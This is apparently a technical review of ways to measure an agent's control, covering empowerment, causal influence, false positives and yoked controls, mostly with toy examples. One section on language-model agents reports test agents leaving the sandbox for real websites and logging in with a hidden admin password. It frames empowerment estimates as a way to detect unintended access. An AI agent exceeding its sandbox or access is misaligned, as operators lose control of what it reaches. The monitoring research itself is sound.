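Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, use a larger example to show why they prefer capacity to mutual information under a uniform policy. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, it almost always ends up in the first state, so the mutual information is only about 0.056 nats. Capacity is 0.693 nats, or one bit, because the best policy takes the last action half the time. Capacity therefore reflects the two outcomes the agent can choose between, regardless of how many actions lead to each.

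Over long horizons, many action sequences lead to the same state. Jung and colleagues describe a state with two actions that lead to different places, one of which is a trap. After five steps, 32 sequences are possible, and most end in the trap. They calculate an effective number of choices by raising e to the mutual information, in nats, between action sequences and final states. Under the uniform policy, this number falls from 2 at one step to 1.75, 1.45, 1.26 and 1.14 at two, three, four and five steps. Under the best policy, it stays at 2.

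Capacity therefore does not depend on how a designer lists the actions. Adding two duplicates of "right", which changed several of the earlier scores, leaves the hand's empowerment over the box at one bit. The drawback of this stability is that rare options count as much as common ones. If only one sequence in a million moved the box, and the agent did not know which, its empowerment over the box would still be one bit.

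### Information about the state and feedback between actions

The calculations so far assume a known state, such as "the hand is beside the box", so they give state-dependent empowerment. Context-free empowerment averages the effects of each action over all states before taking the maximum. Suppose the hand is beside the box half the time and far away the other half. The average state-dependent empowerment is 0.5 bits. Averaged over both positions, going right moves the box with probability 1/2 and the other actions never move it, so the context-free empowerment is 0.322 bits. Salge and colleagues report a proof that the context-free value is never larger than the average state-dependent value. Partial knowledge of the state gives a value between the two, or equal to one of them.

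The rigged ball's response to the hand depends on a coin toss, so the hand's empowerment over it depends on what the state includes. If the coin has already landed and its result is part of the state, the hand can choose whether the ball moves, which gives it one bit of empowerment. If the coin is hidden, each action moves the ball half the time and the empowerment is zero. The hand's empowerment over the honest ball is zero in both cases. Empowerment can therefore distinguish the two balls, which averages could not, but only if the state includes the coin.

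Empowerment also depends on feedback, which raises capacity by making outcomes more dependable. Open-loop empowerment assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, while closed-loop empowerment lets later actions respond to what has happened. Suppose pushes fail one time in ten, the hand starts beside the box, and the goal is to move the box exactly one cell in two steps. A fixed plan to push once succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but a closed-loop plan that pushes again only if the first push fails succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

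Ordinary mutual information is unsuitable once actions respond to readings. A hand that copies the ball's last movement shares information with the ball without affecting it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, therefore define closed-loop empowerment as the maximum of directed information, a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990:

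I(A → Y) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁)

At each step, this measures how much the actions so far improve the prediction of the new reading over a prediction from the earlier readings alone. The copying hand scores zero because its actions do not help predict the ball's next movement.

Most early work used the open-loop form, and Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would seldom make much difference. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the closed-loop form because people watch what happens as they act. They also count whole trajectories rather than final states. If the hand starts beside the box and takes two steps, the box can end in three positions but follow four trajectories, because the hand can push it one cell at either the first step or the second. Counting trajectories therefore raises empowerment over the box from 1.585 bits to 2.

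### Empowerment over the whole state or over one object

If Y contains the whole state, the hand's one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, whether or not it is near the box, because each of the three actions puts the hand in a different position. The box makes a difference only at two steps. Beside it, the hand can move right and then left, returning to its starting cell but leaving the box one cell further on. This adds a sixth reachable state to the five reachable elsewhere and raises empowerment from 2.322 to 2.585 bits. The ball adds nothing at any horizon, because its movement carries no information about the actions.

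Whole-state empowerment is a reasonable measure of how many options an agent has. In one task that Jung and colleagues studied in 2012, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects and delivers a passenger. The taxi's three-step empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats. It was lowest in the corners and rose near a waiting passenger or, with the passenger aboard, near the destination, because picking up and dropping off gave the taxi new ways to change its environment. Finding out what an agent controls, however, requires calculating empowerment separately for each object, which again depends on having a list of objects.

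### Approximations for large systems

The computation needed for an exact calculation grows very quickly with the number of steps. Each round must compare every pair of action sequences, and with three actions there are 59,049 sequences of ten steps, or about 3.5 billion pairs. Jung and colleagues mostly limited themselves to three or five steps. They learned a model of the dynamics from experience and estimated the divergences by random sampling.

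Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende proposed a cheaper method in 2015, based on a bound published by David Barber and Felix Agakov in 2003. A neural network, the decoder, guesses the action from its result. If q(a | y) is the probability that the decoder gives to the true action, then

I(A; Y) ≥ H(A) + average of ln q(a | y)

If the hand beside the box chooses uniformly among its three actions, H(A) is ln 3. The ideal decoder assigns probability 1 to "right" when the box moves, and 1/2 each to "stay" and "left" when it doesn't. The average of ln q is then −(2/3) ln 2, and the bound equals the true value of 0.637 nats. A worse decoder gives a lower figure. Training the decoder and the action probabilities together raises the bound towards the capacity. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can be derived in the same way, except that the ideal decoder is recalculated exactly in each round.

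A low value can mean either that the agent has little influence or that the decoder has failed to detect it. The method is therefore better at showing control than at ruling it out, provided the average is taken over data the decoder was not trained on.

Another shortcut compares a predictor that receives the action with one that doesn't, much as the passive and active models did. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents according to how much lower the loss was with the action. They connect this difference to a lower bound on empowerment, but only under three assumptions about how the predictors encode information. In a task with three rooms, their agent needed 670,000 frames on average to succeed consistently, compared with 6.7 million for an agent with no bonus and 330,000 for one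 rewarded for novelty. In a task with a key and a door, the bonus made no significant difference. Like Ye's agency gain, such rewards can fail by leading the policy to choose almost the same action every time.

### The linear-Gaussian method

When actions and states are continuous, a simplified model can replace the search over policies. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, describe the method in four steps:

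1. Predict what the system would do with no action, and calculate how much a small action at each moment would change the final state. A matrix F holds these sensitivities, and a second matrix C selects the part of the state that counts.
2. Assume that the agent draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ.
3. Add sensor noise with covariance N, so that arbitrarily small differences do not count as distinct outcomes.
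4. Find the Σ that maximises

½ ln |C F Σ Fᵀ Cᵀ + N| − ½ ln |N|

while keeping the total variance of the actions, their "power", within a budget P. Without this limit, as Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) explain in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, the information could grow without bound, because stronger and stronger actions would stand out ever more clearly from the noise.

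Water-filling solves the last step. For example, a hand can push two boxes at once. A unit of force moves the light box two cells and the heavy box one cell, and the sensor noise for each has a variance of 1. If p₁ and p₂ are the power given to the light and heavy boxes, the information is ½ ln(1 + 4p₁) + ½ ln(1 + p₂). The split that maximizes it works like water in a tank whose floor is at height 1/4 on the light box's side and 1 on the heavy box's side. One unit of power fills the tank to a level of 9/8, which puts 7/8 on the light box and 1/8 on the heavy one and gives an empowerment of 0.811 nats. With a budget below 3/4, all the power goes to the light box because the water never reaches the higher floor.

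The method is fast, but it measures only the effects of small departures from inaction. In a continuous version of the running example, with a gap between the hand and the box, a small enough hand movement would not move the box. The sensitivity and the estimated empowerment would then both be zero, even if the hand could easily cross the gap within the horizon. The method is therefore a poor fit for tasks in which control begins with contact.

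Shah and colleagues extend the method to groups by treating the other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. Each agent in turn finds the action distribution that maximizes its empowerment given everyone else's, and the procedure repeats until no agent can gain by changing. They tested it on two simulated pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each driven by an agent that sought empowerment over its own pendulum's angle. When one motor was much stronger, its agent tended to hold its pendulum upright and restrain the other. When the motors were comparable, both pendulums could reach the upright position.

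In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the usual rule of aligning with neighbours led them all to fly the same way, and their average empowerment over heading fell steadily. When the agents instead maximised their own empowerment, they split into two streams flying in opposite directions and kept more control over their headings. An agent's empowerment therefore depends on what other agents do as well as on its own abilities, so a value measured when it is alone may not hold when others are present.

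### Estimates for language-model agents

Agents built on language models act by writing text, clicking links or calling software tools, so nobody can list all their possible actions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use records of such agents at work to estimate what they call effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between an action and the state at a randomly chosen later step, given the current state. They calculate it under the agent's own policy instead of maximizing it over policies, so it is a lower bound on empowerment as usually defined. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state, such as a hand that always pushes a box, would score zero even if other actions would lead to different states.

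Their algorithm converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. Neural networks then learn to distinguish the observation that came next from others drawn at random from different records. They produce two scores, one using only the present observation and the other also using the action. The estimate is the average difference between these scores. Each score comes from a lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. It can also be negative, although true mutual information cannot.

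In small text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values can be calculated, their rank correlation with the estimates was between 0.80 and 0.94. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. The available moves were the same in both conditions, so the channel's capacity had not changed and the agents were using less of it.

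Song and colleagues also tested four models, all since superseded, on simulated websites. Empowerment estimates correlated strongly with task rewards on three of the four types of site (between 0.83 and 0.94), but not on the shopping site. Across all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39. On the simulated Reddit site, one model had a high estimate despite failing its tasks, because in 40 per cent of its attempts it went to real websites outside the test. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, smaller models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages, which also raised their estimates. The commands did determine the messages, so the models had some influence on their environment, but it didn't help them with the task.

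In one experiment, the password for an administration page was hidden somewhere on the site. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, found it and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to notice when an agent gains more access than its operators intended. The negative average shows that the estimator's errors are large compared with the differences it has to detect. Valid user names alone did not score significantly higher than invalid ones.

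### Dependence on the horizon and the sensor

Critics of empowerment most often object that someone has to choose the horizon, and the result may depend on that choice. With one empty cell between hand and box, the hand has no control over the box at a horizon of one step and one bit of control at two steps. Tiomkin and colleagues call the horizon the essential free parameter of the theory and offer a partial solution. In the linear systems they studied, the effects of an action fade, so only recent actions influence the present output. Capacity therefore levels off as the horizon grows, and one can use the system's dynamics to choose the horizon.

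That solution does not help with the box, which stays wherever the hand leaves it. On an endless row, empowerment from beside the box is log₂(n + 1) bits after n steps, which grows without limit. For objects like this, the question has to specify a horizon, such as "Can the hand move the box within two steps?" That question has a definite answer, and it may be the right question for a robot with a deadline anyway.

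The choice of sensor seems to be more than a technicality. Shah and colleagues contrast their divided flock with a 2019 model by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to keep as many different future views as possible open to them and flew together in the same direction. Both models reward agents for preserving options, but Shah and colleagues' model counts headings instead of views. The methods differ in other ways too, so the sensor may not account for the whole difference. Every test in this family requires a decision about which outcomes to distinguish, and empowerment makes that decision explicit in the definition of Y.

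Another objection to empowerment, which also applies to causal action influence, is that it doesn't measure what the agent actually did. Its defenders can reply that a measure of potential control shouldn't. Replacing the maximum with the agent's real policy would not make it a measure of actual control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that someone who pursues a known goal in a fully predictable way generates no directed information, because their actions don't vary, even if they cause everything that happens. We still need a baseline to find out whether the hand moved the box on a particular occasion.

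Empowerment also does not include the energy that actions use. An agent that calculates it from a faulty model gets only the empowerment it would have if the model were correct. Estimates from recorded data can be wrong if the environment changes on an outside schedule that happens to match the agent's actions.

### Options that serve no goal

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally, whether or not anybody would ever want it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it with a measure of human power, proposed by Heitzig and Potham in 2026, that starts from goals. For each goal g on a list, the capability C(g) is the probability that a person would attain g if they pursued it. The measure adds these up:

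Power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is at least 1, and larger values give more weight to goals that the person can attain reliably.

With ζ = 1 and one empty cell between the hand and the box, the hand can attain either of the goals "the box has moved after two steps" and "the box has not moved after two steps" with certainty. Its power is therefore log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the same as its empowerment. For the goals "the ball has moved after ten steps" and "the ball has not moved after ten steps", the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001 whatever the hand does. They add up to 1, so the hand's power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

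A high probability of achieving a single goal does not show that an agent has control, because the goal may be about to come true anyway. The agent shows control only when its probabilities of achieving mutually exclusive goals, each measured while it pursues that goal, add up to more than 1. If its actions made no difference, each outcome would have the same probability whichever goal it pursued, so the sum could not exceed 1.

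Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a more general relation. Let G be the goal that the person is pursuing, unknown to an observer, and let ξ be the resulting trajectory. Then

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E

where B is a number that increases with the person's power. If people usually attain their goals, an observer can usually tell what the goal was by looking at what happened, so the trajectory must carry at least B bits about the goal. The goal can influence the trajectory only through the actions, so the actions must carry at least as much. Empowerment is the most that any actions could carry. High power therefore guarantees some empowerment.

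The reverse does not hold. In their main counterexample, a person has four possible goals and three steps, and a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work. One set is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8³ = 512 trajectories and 9 bits of empowerment. The other set lets the person attain any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or do nothing, which gives 13 trajectories and 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switchboard and make every goal unattainable. More switches or steps would strengthen its preference.

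Information can also remain the same while control becomes useless. Suppose a person attains whichever of two goals they pursue 90 per cent of the time, until someone secretly swaps the controls. The person now gets the other goal 90 per cent of the time and never the one they pursue. An observer who knows about the swap can infer the intended goal as well as before, so I(G; ξ) is still 0.9 bits. Channel capacity is also unchanged, because it depends on how well the outcomes distinguish the actions, not on whether the person gets what they want.

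Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments to see how often the measures disagree in worlds that weren't designed to separate them. Each environment had 50 states, and each state had eight actions and five outcomes, all of them possible goals. The average empowerment was 0.585 bits. Rankings of the states by empowerment and by power were similar but not the same, with a Kendall correlation of 0.581, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The simulation made agreement more likely because it contained no useless options or swapped controls.

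According to the paper, the language model Claude carried out the derivations and drafted the text. Readers can check the switchboard result, at least, using only the counting above. The paper's measure also depends on a designer's choices, because someone must supply the list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. If a goal is left off the list, a person could lose the ability to attain it without any fall in their measured power.

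## False positives and how to guard against them

A measure of control gives a false positive when it is above zero for an agent that has no control. This can happen in four main ways. A hidden variable may drive both the action and the outcome. A schedule unconnected with the agent may coincide with its actions, or an analyst may mistake the schedule for an action. The test may count random variation in the outcome as a response to the agent. Or a learned model may predict an effect that doesn't exist. Some tests are more vulnerable to these errors than others.

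| Source of the error | Tests it can mislead | What still gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variable behind action and outcome | Every test that works from recorded steps, including passive and active models and estimates of causal action influence or empowerment | Repeating the step with another action and everything else unchanged |
| Schedule that coincides with the actions | The same tests, and even an exact calculation of empowerment if the model labels the schedule as an action | Choosing the actions at random |
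| Random variation | Comparisons of two runs with separate random draws, entropy, and rewards for the amount of movement | Comparing distributions of outcomes over many steps |
| Errors of a learned model | The null test, causal action influence, and any other comparison between a network's own predictions | Scoring the predictions against new outcomes |

### A clock behind the hand and the lamp

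Suppose a clock with four positions stands beside the row of cells and advances one position per step. A lamp is off in the first two positions and on in the last two. The hand has no connection to the lamp, but it follows the same clock. In the first two positions it stays nine times in ten and otherwise goes right. In the last two it goes right nine times in ten and otherwise stays. The record shows the hand's actions and the lamp, but not the clock. Over 400 steps, the average counts are:

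| | Hand goes right | Hand stays |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with the lamp off | 20 | 180 |
| Steps with the lamp on | 180 | 20 |
| Share of steps with the lamp on | 90% | 10% |

The hand seems to raise the chance of light by 80 percentage points. A passive model that receives only the lamp's previous state can predict the next one with a probability of only 1/2, because the lamp is equally likely to stay the same or switch. An active model, which also receives the action, gains an average of 0.368 nats per step over the passive model. Causal action influence, calculated from this record, is also 0.368 nats, and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm gives the same value for the hand's empowerment over the lamp. The tests all use the same misleading frequencies, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

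Now let a coin choose the hand's action. Each of the four cells in the table then holds 100 steps on average, and the lamp is on half the time after either action:

P(on | do(right)) = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½ = P(on | do(stay))

All of the measures fall to zero. The lamp behaves exactly as before, but the clock no longer affects the hand.

Recording the clock would also work here, because within each half of the cycle the lamp does the same thing whichever way the hand moves. That comparison is possible only because the hand sometimes departs from the clock, which gives its policy full support. A passive model given the lamp's last two states would also solve the problem, since it could predict the lamp perfectly and knowing the action would not improve the prediction. This works only when the hidden cause leaves a trace in the lamp's history, as a regular clock does.

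### A schedule mistaken for a choice

A false positive can arise without a common cause. The hand might repeat its own cycle, staying for two steps and then going right for two, and happen to start in time with the lamp. Collecting more data does not help, because the two cycles stay in step. A statistical test that treats every step as separate evidence would give an increasingly significant result.

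Animals can face the same problem. In 1948 B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food at times unrelated to their behaviour. Steele (2019) describes the question as whether an animal can be fooled into persisting with a behaviour that does not cause the outcome. In later studies, pigeons first earned food by pecking a key and then received it whether or not they pecked. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* reports that pecking often fell to almost nothing. A bird that pecks less often can also discover that the food comes anyway.

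A mistake in the model can produce the same false result without any coincidence in the data. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, constructs a toy system in which a one-bit external schedule sets the next state of the outside world and the agent's actions have no effect. The correct model includes the schedule in the state. For any given state, all actions then lead to the same distribution of outcomes, so the channel capacity is 0 bits. If the schedule is instead modeled as the agent's action, "action 0" always leads to outcome 0 and "action 1" to outcome 1, so the capacity is 1 bit.

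In both cases the arithmetic is correct, but the wrong variable is treated as the action. An engineer who mistook the clock's signal for the hand's command would likewise calculate one bit of empowerment over the lamp. Making the hand move at random would not correct the figure, because the calculation never uses the hand's actual movements. To discover the mistake, the engineer would have to try to set the supposed command through the agent, and would find that the agent can't change it.

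Tsiokos adds a second check, a system that changes over time but has only one available action. Its empowerment is 0 bits at horizons of one, two and three steps, because an agent with no alternatives can't send any information through the channel. Both results follow directly from the definitions, so they are useful for checking a model or program, not as discoveries about agents. Tsiokos also assumes that the list of actions is given and leaves open how to find it. The schedule example therefore shows the error but not how to detect it in an unfamiliar system.

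### Noise that looks like a response

A toy that shakes by itself moves a lot, whether or not anyone is pulling it. *From Kicking to Causality* (Xu and Triesch, 2025) studies this problem with a simulated infant lying in a crib under a mobile. At each 0.6-second step, the infant chooses whether to apply no force or full force in a random direction at each of 12 joints. It then sees the result as an image of the scene compressed to 64 numbers. The infant is unconnected to the mobile for the first 500 steps, tied to it by an invisible rope on one limb for the next 1,500, and unconnected again for the last 500.

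Their Causal Action Influence Score, despite its name, is not the causal action influence of Seitzer and colleagues. It measures how far the distribution of outcomes after an action a lies from the distribution of outcomes in general:

C(a) = W(p(h | a), p(h))

Here h is what the infant sees next, and W is the 1-Wasserstein distance. If we picture each distribution as a heap of earth, W is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counted as the amount of earth times the distance it travels. For outcomes on a line,

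W = ∫₀¹ |q₁(τ) − q₂(τ)| dτ

where q₁(τ) and q₂(τ) are the values below which a fraction τ of each distribution lies. For the box, which moves one time in three overall, going right scores 2/3 and the other two actions score 1/3. For the ball, every action scores zero. Xu and Triesch trained networks to predict 49 of these values, from τ = 0.02 to 0.98, with and without the action.

One experiment with a simulated infant compared the Causal Action Influence Score with two simpler rewards: how far the mobile moved, and how far its compressed image moved in a 64-dimensional space. When the mobile moved only if the infant pulled it, all three rewards led the infant to move the tied limb more. In the noisy condition, a randomly directed force of 40 newtons acted on the mobile at every update of the physics simulation, 200 times a second. The two simpler rewards were then high and erratic in all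 three phases of the experiment, and the infant did not learn which limb controlled the mobile. The causal score for the tied limb still rose while the rope was in place and stayed above the scores for the other limbs.

Xu and Triesch present these results as curves and give no detection rates, so it is hard to say how reliable the score is. The experiment also doesn't fully support their explanation. They call the simpler rewards correlation-based, but neither reward measures how movement relates to the action. The learning algorithm has to find that relation by averaging the reward for each choice. Because the shaking doesn't depend on the infant, it should largely cancel out in a long enough average, so the failure is probably due to strong noise and only 1,500 steps of contact.

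They also call the shaking a confounding variable, but a confounder would have to influence the infant's actions too, as the clock influences the hand. The score doesn't guard against confounding. In the clock example, the lamp is on 50% of the time overall and 90% of the time when the hand goes right, so going right scores 0.4.

Noise can also raise the score because a distance is never negative, so estimation errors do not cancel. If the hand goes right only ten times, the share of those steps on which the ball moves will differ from the true 1/2 by 0.12 on average, and the ball will get a score of about that size. After 1,000 such steps, the average error falls to 0.013. Estimates of mutual information from small samples have the same upward bias. The untied limbs in the simulation are useful because their scores measure how much apparent influence noise alone produces.

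Xu and Triesch added a bonus for surprise, the error in predicting the outcome of an action. With this bonus, the simulated infant briefly moved the limb more after the rope disappeared, as real infants do. An observer who judged control by how vigorously the infant kicked would have concluded that the infant had control just after it had lost it.

### Yoked controls

In the original experiments, a ribbon ties an infant's foot to a mobile, and the infant usually begins to kick more. The experimenter knows that the infant moves the mobile and wants to find out whether the infant's behaviour depends on having that control. More kicking is not enough to show this, because the mobile's movement might simply excite the infant. *On the emergence of agency* (2022) notes that a condition in which the mobile moves independently of the infant can separate the two explanations.

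In a yoked control, one subject, the master, controls a stimulus, and a partner receives the same stimulus at the same times regardless of what the partner does. The psychologist John Watson let two-month-olds move a hanging toy by moving their heads. According to *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds*, these infants moved their heads more and began to smile and coo at the toy, while infants in the yoked condition showed no comparable reaction.

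A looser form of matching compares groups instead of pairs. In *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) fitted infants with bracelets that lit up and played tones. For 20 infants, a sharp movement of one arm set off both bracelets. For another 17, the bracelets went off about as often, but at random. Excluding one extreme case, average arm activity, measured by accelerometers, was 0.301 in the infants with control and 0.195 in those without. Activity rose during the session in both groups, so a before-and-after comparison would have suggested sensitivity to control even in infants who had no control.

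The infants with control also moved the arm that triggered the bracelets more than the other arm, 0.337 against 0.265. Both arms received the same lights and sounds, so general excitement cannot explain that difference. Tcaci Popescu and colleagues tested one group after the other instead of assigning infants at random, which weakens the comparison between groups. An earlier experiment in the same laboratory, with 104 infants and a cartoon face on a screen, found no significant difference in overall activity, although activity increased faster in infants with control.

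Even a clear difference is weak evidence of what the infant understands. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020) describes a simulated "babybot" that reproduced the infants' behaviour by conditioning alone, without any causal model of itself and the mobile.

Yoking matches the stimuli, but not what each subject is doing when a stimulus arrives. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) explains how this undermined early research on whether the spinal cord can learn without the brain. Researchers cut the spinal cords of rats and let one hind leg hang above a salt solution. Whenever the master rat's leg dropped into the solution, a shock made it lift. A yoked rat received the same shocks at the same moments. The master's leg spent less time in the solution, which looked like learning.

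Critics named Church and Lerner pointed out that a purely mechanical leg would give the same result. When the yoked leg drops first, it stays in the solution until the master's leg drops too and both get a shock. The master's leg never has to wait. Grau and colleagues therefore measured how long the leg stayed up after each lift:

Duration = (60 s − seconds in solution) / (number of lifts + 1)

They calculated the durations for every minute of training. A master rat that responded only mechanically would lift its leg more often than its yoked partner, so its durations would be shorter, if anything. Instead, durations grew steadily in master rats and not in yoked ones, although very intense shocks did make the masters respond mechanically.

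We could run a similar test in the running example by recording a box's movements while one hand pushes it, then replaying them in front of a second hand, which has no influence on them. The second hand's score should be zero. But yoking does not remove a schedule that both hands share. If both follow the clock and the first is always beside the box, the box moves in 82 per cent of the steps on which the second hand goes right and in 18 per cent of those on which it stays.

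### Model errors and rare contacts

Suppose a network has learned, from an unlucky sample, that the ball moves 55 per cent of the time when the hand goes right and 45 per cent when it stays still. The true figure is 50 per cent in both cases. An estimate of causal action influence that compares these predictions with their average comes to 0.005 nats. This estimate cannot reveal the error because it uses only the network's own predictions. Scoring the predictions against new movements of the ball does reveal it, because they do worse than a passive model that always gives 50 per cent, and the gain is −0.005 nats. The null test also uses real outcomes, but it still depends on the network's prediction of what would happen without the hand.

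A threshold removes most small errors of this kind. The few that remain still matter when real contact is rare. Suppose the hand touches the box once in 1,000 steps, and a detector finds every contact but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other steps. In 100,000 steps there are 100 contacts and 99,900 other steps, so the detector raises 100 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only 100 of 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, are right. This share is the detector's precision. In general,

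Precision = s p / (s p + f (1 − p))

where p is the frequency of contact, s is the share of contacts that the detector finds, and f is its false-alarm rate. For 90 per cent of the alarms to be right at p = 1/1,000, even a detector that misses nothing could raise a false alarm only about once in 9,000 steps.

A test set with equal numbers of contacts and other steps hides the problem. With 500 of each, the same detector finds every contact and raises 5 false alarms, so its accuracy is 99.5 per cent and 99 per cent of its alarms are right. Accuracy on a natural record is also a poor guide, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9 per cent of steps.

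In robot pushing, the null test misclassified 5.1 per cent of a balanced set, but this figure doesn't determine its precision when contact is rare. If contact occurred once in 1,500 steps, precision would be below 1 per cent if all the errors were false alarms, and 100 per cent if they were all missed contacts. The area under the ROC curve is also unaffected by how rare control is. In the sliding task of Seitzer and colleagues, the entropy score had an area of 0.96 but an average precision of only 0.47.

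Chuck and colleagues reported separate rates of false alarms and misses for their 2023 detector in Breakout, so we can calculate its precision, the share of detections that are real bounces. The detector raised 2.4 false alarms per 1,000 steps and missed 7 per cent of bounces. With one bounce per 1,000 steps, these rates imply a precision of 28 per cent. Requiring the paddle and ball to be close together raises precision to 98 per cent.

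False alarms also accumulate over an episode. If a test has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent. A training method that keeps every episode with a detected interaction would keep more than a third of the 50-step episodes in which the agent touched nothing.

### Safeguards and missed detections

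Randomising the actions protects against clocks and schedules, including ones nobody has thought of, but the random numbers must be independent of the environment. If a simulator draws the hand's action and the ball's movement from two generators with the same seed, the actions will match the ball's movement. Randomising does not prevent false positives caused by model errors or small samples.

To guard against false positives from estimation error, we can replace the recorded actions with noise that matches their mean, variance and autocorrelation, as in Ye's control group, and rerun the whole test. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores that estimation error alone produces. The score for the real actions should exceed nearly all of them. This check would not have detected the false positive caused by the clock, because the hand's real actions follow the clock, unlike the independent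 noise.

Testing with an object that the agent certainly cannot affect can reveal more kinds of error. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes an experimental control as a deliberate set of conditions that encodes an assumption based on prior knowledge. Here the assumption might be that the hand cannot reach a second ball behind glass, so every alarm for that ball is false. The object's motion should be about as unpredictable as that of the objects of interest, since a motionless object would seldom cause an alarm. The designer should not use it to train the model or set the threshold. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, we need about 30,000 independent steps without an alarm.

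Anyone reporting a detector's results should also give its precision at the frequency of contact expected in use, together with the share of contacts it misses. A stricter threshold improves one at the expense of the other. Suppose the detector's score follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for ordinary steps and on 3 for contacts, which occur once in 1,000 steps:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Contacts missed | Precision |
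|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% | 7% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% | 32% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 76% | 70% |

Tightening a threshold removes the least surprising contacts first, so the missed contacts are not a random selection. In the earlier example with passive and active models, tightening the passive threshold from −1 to −1.2 would miss every push, since a push scores −1.099. It would remove no false alarms, because the ball never caused any.

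Psychologists separate a subject's ability to distinguish two situations from its bias towards one answer, and moving the threshold for giving that answer changes only the bias. Killeen proposed in 1978 that superstitious behaviour comes from bias, not from a failure to tell the situations apart. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe repeated his experiment with six pigeons in *Is Superstitious Responding a Matter of Detectability?* Bias can be sensible because, as *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* notes, a false belief in a cause may do an animal less harm than failing to learn that rustling leaves mean a predator. A robot looking for places to practise can likewise tolerate many false alarms, but someone deciding whether the robot broke a vase cannot.

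A second, independent check can raise precision without a stricter threshold. If we could retest each of the 1,099 alarms in the earlier example with the same error rates, all 100 contacts would pass but only about 10 of the false alarms would, so precision would rise from 9 to 91 per cent. The second check needs new evidence, which usually means acting on the world again, because running the same network on the same data would repeat its mistakes.

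## What interventions cost and when observation is enough

Acting on the world again is the surest way to check a suspicious result, but it takes time and can break things. The tests differ in how much intervention they need. Comparing two versions of the same step requires the agent to do something it would not otherwise have done. Passive and active models, agency gain and learned estimates of causal action influence can all start from a record of what the agent did anyway. Such records are easy to collect, and many already exist, but their value depends largely on how the agent chose its actions.

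### Records from an agent that never varies

If the hand always moves right when it is beside the box, knowing its action doesn't improve the prediction, as with Ye's nearly constant policy. The measured dependence is zero, even though the hand completely controls the box.

The same record would fit a box with a motor, which rolls away whenever the hand is next to it, whatever the hand does there. The two boxes behave differently only if the hand stays:

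| | Hand beside the box goes right | Hand beside the box stays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary box | Moves | Does not move |
| Motorised box | Moves | Moves |
| Steps in the record | All | None |

A million more steps under the same policy would leave the last column empty, but a single rest would be enough to answer the question. If the hand rested at random, on average once in 100 steps, an observer would need to watch the box for 299 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one rest.

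When outcomes are random, the actions must vary far more. Suppose an analyst uses 1,000 steps to compare how often the ball moves when the hand goes right and when it stays. With 500 steps of each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03. With 990 of one and 10 of the other, it is 0.16, and the analyst would need about 25,000 steps at that ratio to bring it down to 0.03.

A policy can also keep an agent out of the states where its control could be observed. In a 2023 paper, Chuck and colleagues trained a simulated robot to push a block past penalty areas. After 5 million steps, an ordinary learning agent and Causal Dynamics Learning both scored −30, the score of a robot that never touches the block. Observing such a robot can't show whether it could move the block. The Chain of Interaction Skills, which looks for contact, reached −21.6 within 700,000 steps.

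### When a record is enough

A record can replace an experiment under three conditions. It must contain varied actions in each relevant state. Nothing outside the record may influence both the action and the outcome, as the clock did for the hand and the lamp. And the model fitted to the record must be good enough to capture the effect. For each state s and action a, the first two conditions give

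P(x | s, do(a)) = P(x | s, a)

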